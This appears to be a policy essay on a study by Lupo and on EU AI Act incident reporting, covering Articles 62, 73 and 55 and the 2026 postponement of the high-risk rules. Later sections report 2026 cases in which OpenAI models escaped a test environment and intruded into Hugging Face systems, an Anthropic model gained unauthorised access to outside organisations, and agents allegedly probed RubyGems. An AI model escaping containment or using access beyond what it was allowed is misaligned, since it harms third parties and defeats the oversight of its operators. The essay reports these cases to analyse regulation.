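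Frequency is also a poor guide to what needs a rule. Pornographic content accounts for 0.2% of the issue labels in Lupo's chart, or roughly three incidents, and harassment and impersonation together account for less than 1%. Anyone who set priorities by these counts would have dealt with these issues last. But in 2026 the EU added bans to the Act on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material, citing the spread of such systems since the Act's adoption. The bans clearly fit Lupo's theory that harm leads to rules, but they could hardly have been predicted from his counts.

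The comparison works better between documents of the same kind. In the 2022 study, Lupo compared the 2018 charter on AI in courts by CEPEJ, the justice commission he advises on AI, with the other guidelines. The charter's principles don't cover who is responsible when a system fails, which 54% of the documents discuss, or involving the people affected in a system's development, which 38% discuss. These gaps are easy to interpret because people who wrote other guidelines thought the subjects worth including.

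The comparison also works when a subject is almost absent from the documents, since the exact percentages then matter much less. Only three of the 108 documents mention investigating incidents. In two of them, the trade union federation UNI Global Union and the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation ask that AI systems be open to investigators after something goes wrong. In the third, a 2016 report, the Executive Office of the US President proposes reporting incidents and near misses with self-driving cars. None of the 108 sets out who should collect the data, who should analyse it and by what method. This is the most useful gap Lupo finds, and it is why he calls the draft Act's duty to report serious incidents "groundbreaking".

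## The reporting duty the study backed and what became of it

Lupo recommends that public bodies collect and investigate AI incidents, because the editors of the private databases answer to nobody outside them. He also recommends that lawmakers write AI law so that they can change it quickly as evidence arrives. The first recommendation draws partly on research into other high-risk industries, where regulators need firms' records of failures to trace causes, warn others who face the same danger and correct later designs. Lupo thought the 2021 draft of the AI Act went a long way towards both.

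### What the draft required

Lupo considered the draft's reporting duty "groundbreaking" compared with the ethics guidelines, which barely addressed the subject. As he describes it, providers must report serious incidents, and malfunctions that breach fundamental rights obligations, as soon as they become aware of them. National authorities investigate and send the information to the European Commission with suitable metadata. The Commission then analyses the market for similar AI systems.

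Article 62 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) applied only to providers of high-risk systems, a limit that Lupo's summary leaves out. It usually would not have covered a chatbot or recommendation engine that did harm. Providers had to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where it happened. The report was due once they had established that their system caused the incident, or probably did, and no more than 15 days after they learned of it.

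Article 62 also has no step in which the Commission analyses the market. That part of Lupo's summary closely follows the proposal's explanatory memorandum, where the Commission described its plans. The memorandum is not binding, so Lupo credits the draft law with a little more than it contained.

The draft's definition of a serious incident included events that "might have led" to a death or another grave harm. The final law's definition covers only events that do lead to such harm, so it excludes the near misses that Lupo counts as AI incidents.

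### The duty in the final Act

Article 62 became Article 73. Under the final definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
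- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the clause as it stood in July 2026. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

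The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. Article 62 of the draft had no such requirement, so the final law is closer to what Lupo described on this point.

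But the company investigates its own failure. Lupo expected the official system to produce better and more accountable data than the private databases, and whether it does will depend largely on how closely the authorities check what companies send them. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to warn other developers or publish the reports, so researchers may still have to count news stories.

Article 55 contains a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models, so the clause that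 Lupo praised would not have covered the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Late guidance and postponed rules

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 26 September, with a template for reports. Its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November, particularly on how the duty fits with other reporting rules. The Commission also said it wanted the EU's approach to align with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, which could eventually make official reports comparable across countries.

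The Commission's consultation page has only the draft guidance, and it is unclear whether a final version exists. The draft wouldn't help the developers of the largest models anyway, because it does not cover reports under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025, introduction).

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which determine what counts as high-risk and what providers of such systems must do. The regulation neither amends nor postpones Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

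Article 73 probably has little or no practical effect yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. To enforce it today, an authority would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before those rules apply. The official data on high-risk systems that Lupo hoped for may not begin to arrive until more than four years after his article.

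Even then, many systems will be exempt. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, new copies of an unchanged older model are exempt too. A company could therefore sell the same program for screening job applicants for years without having to report a serious incident. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. This deadline matters because government had the second-largest share of incidents in Lupo's count by sector.

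Article 73 also doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law. The 2026 regulation treats machinery the same way, but it requires the Commission to add equivalents of Article 73 and other duties to machinery law by August 2028, a deadline that doesn't exist for vehicle law.

### The first reports under Article 55

The EU did not postpone Article 55, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The first major case had already occurred in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. It also published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

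On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

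By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are sensible questions, but with a working reporting system the Commission would already have known the answers to the first two.

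It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. In non-binding guidance, the Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

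Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One difficulty is that the attack began during a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 regulation did not change this wording. An internal test that reaches another company's servers does not clearly fall into either category.

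The draft's wording would have settled part of the dispute, because an intrusion into a platform that many developers depend on might well have led to serious harm, even if it did not. Lupo's own definition would also easily cover such an intrusion.

The RubyGems case shows why the definition matters. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. According to Euractiv's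 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift forum.

Euractiv's headline presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules. That goes a bit far, since Euractiv concedes in the article that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. If so, the AI Office will mostly hear from companies about cases they already consider serious, and will learn about the rest from outsiders. Lupo complained that private editors decide arbitrarily what enters their databases, and here the companies decide what to report.

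US reporting rules have a similar weakness. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, but they use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which no breakout so far has clearly met.

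### Whether incidents changed the rules

The events of 2026 fit the first half of Lupo's sequence well. AI systems failed in ways that outsiders had not seen before, investigators examined at least one case, and regulators started asking questions. In September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

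In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also used the incidents to urge EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. This would fix a weakness in Article 55, but so far it is only a request. The EU has not yet changed its reporting rules in response to the agent incidents.

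The clearest new rule of 2026 bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. In the recitals, Parliament and the Council stress the harm to women in particular but name no case, incident report or database.

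Reported cases may well have helped bring about the ban, but the regulation's text does not establish that they did. The argument that such systems have become widespread recalls American road safety, where the total toll mattered more than any single crash. The ban fits Lupo's view that harm leads to rules, but it gives little support to his claim that investigators must first discover how a technology fails, because an app that undresses people in photographs is working as intended.

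The order of events in the EU does not fit Lupo's theory well. The EU wrote the Act, including Article 55, before any known incident like the one at Hugging Face. The incidents are testing an existing law and may help lawmakers correct it.

The EU also postponed its high-risk rules in the same month as the Hugging Face incident. This is weaker evidence against Lupo than it looks, because Parliament and the Council had settled their positions in June, before the incident, and the postponed rules would not have covered it anyway. Their stated reasons were that technical standards were late, that countries had been slow to set up their authorities, and that companies faced higher costs as a result. Still, the delay shows that the timing of a law can depend heavily on matters unrelated to incidents. Regnier said in September that "the AI Act is fully enforced", but this was not true of the high-risk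 rules, the part of the draft that Lupo had discussed at greatest length.

Lupo's second recommendation has had a mixed result. He praised the draft for letting the Commission change the high-risk list quickly, without a new law, and the final Act keeps that power. A change the Commission adopts takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. When the Commission considers an addition to the list, it must take into account harm that has already occurred, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. This requirement is the Act's most direct link between incident records and changes to the rules.

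The Commission does not appear to have used this power so far, and the 2026 regulation did not amend the list. The Commission has little reason to hurry, because the list has no legal effect until December 2027. The quick procedure also would not have suited this year's incidents, because it lets the Commission add uses only within the list's existing areas, such as education, employment and policing, and an agent that attacks another company during a test is not meant for use in any of them. The EU made its 2026 changes, including the new bans and the postponement, through ordinary legislation, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025.
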